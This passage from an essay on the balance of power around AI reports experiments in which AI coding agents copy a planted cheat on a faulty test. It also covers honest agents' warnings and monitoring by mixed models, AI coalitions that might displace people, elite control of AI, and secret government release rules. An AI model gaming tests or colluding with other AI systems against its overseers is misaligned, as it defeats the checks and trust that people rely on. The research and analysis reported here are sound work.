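Criticism from honest agents worked better. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning that named the faulty test and the rule reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. In networks of 256 agents, three rounds after the first agents copied a planted cheater, 30% were cheating if the honest agents kept quiet and 12% if they posted warnings. But in an experiment where the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% cheated despite a warning. Agents seem to have treated official acceptance as permission,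 so a group of AI systems could enforce a bad norm as readily as a good one.

The models also differed in how often they reported the faulty test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did so in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so no developer's models are reliably more honest than the others. A mixed group of monitors may be safer than many copies of one model because its members are less likely to all share the same weakness.

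Vaid's experiments covered only programming tasks, he had usually planted the first cheat, and the agents had little at stake. Real AI allies might have goals of their own. Bales points out that AI systems may cooperate with one another more easily than with people, and that people may have little to offer them. Among chimpanzees, a coalition that overthrows the alpha usually puts another male in his place. AI allies that defeated a dominant AI would need some reason not to replace it with another. If they no longer needed people, that reason would have to be that they cared about people.

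### When the dominant party is human

Even if an AI stays under control, the people who control it may become dominant. Bales mentions the possibility that such a group could use AI to seize power.

Mohseni considers a case in which 5% of the population controls the computing and other supplies that an AI with a capability of 100 depends on. This elite stays better off than before AI until the AI is 92% independent of people, even if the AI cares nothing for it. For everyone else to be better off, the AI needs an alignment of 0.81 when it is half independent and 0.96 when it is 90% independent. The difference arises because Mohseni assumes that ordinary people have less bargaining power and more to lose from a breakdown. If they matched the elite in both respects, they would need no alignment when the AI is half independent. The assumption is plausible because the AI can easily replace one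 ordinary supplier of labour with another.

The government's order to withdraw Anthropic's models raised a similar concern, that a government with the power to stop dangerous AI can also use that power to punish a company it dislikes. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it was not based on formal testing or an agreed threshold, and said that the government's quarrel with Anthropic made its motive hard to judge. Lawfare reported that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyberattack abilities.

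The rules for later models are not public either. A presidential order in June described government review of advanced models as voluntary, and Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully make it compulsory unless an existing or new law authorized it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that outsiders do not know which models it covers or who has access to it. People cannot easily object to an abuse of rules they haven't seen, so even the first condition for levelling is missing here.

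People can still try to see the Trump administration's secret rules for releasing AI models. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the organization Protect Democracy is suing to obtain them. Judges, journalists and voters have some leverage over a human government, which still employs millions of people who could refuse to carry out an order. That leverage would shrink if AI took over those employees' jobs.

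If only one government or company controls an AI, it can quickly shut the AI down if it becomes dangerous, but others may be unable to stop that government or company from using the AI to dominate them. If everyone has a copy of the model's weights, no one can use a monopoly on the model to rule the rest, but no one can withdraw it either. Shared control could reduce both dangers. Several governments could each control something the most capable systems need, such as chips, power or permission to run, so that any of them could stop a system but none could run one alone. They would have to set this up while they still need one another, because a government that could already run such a system by itself would have little reason to agree.
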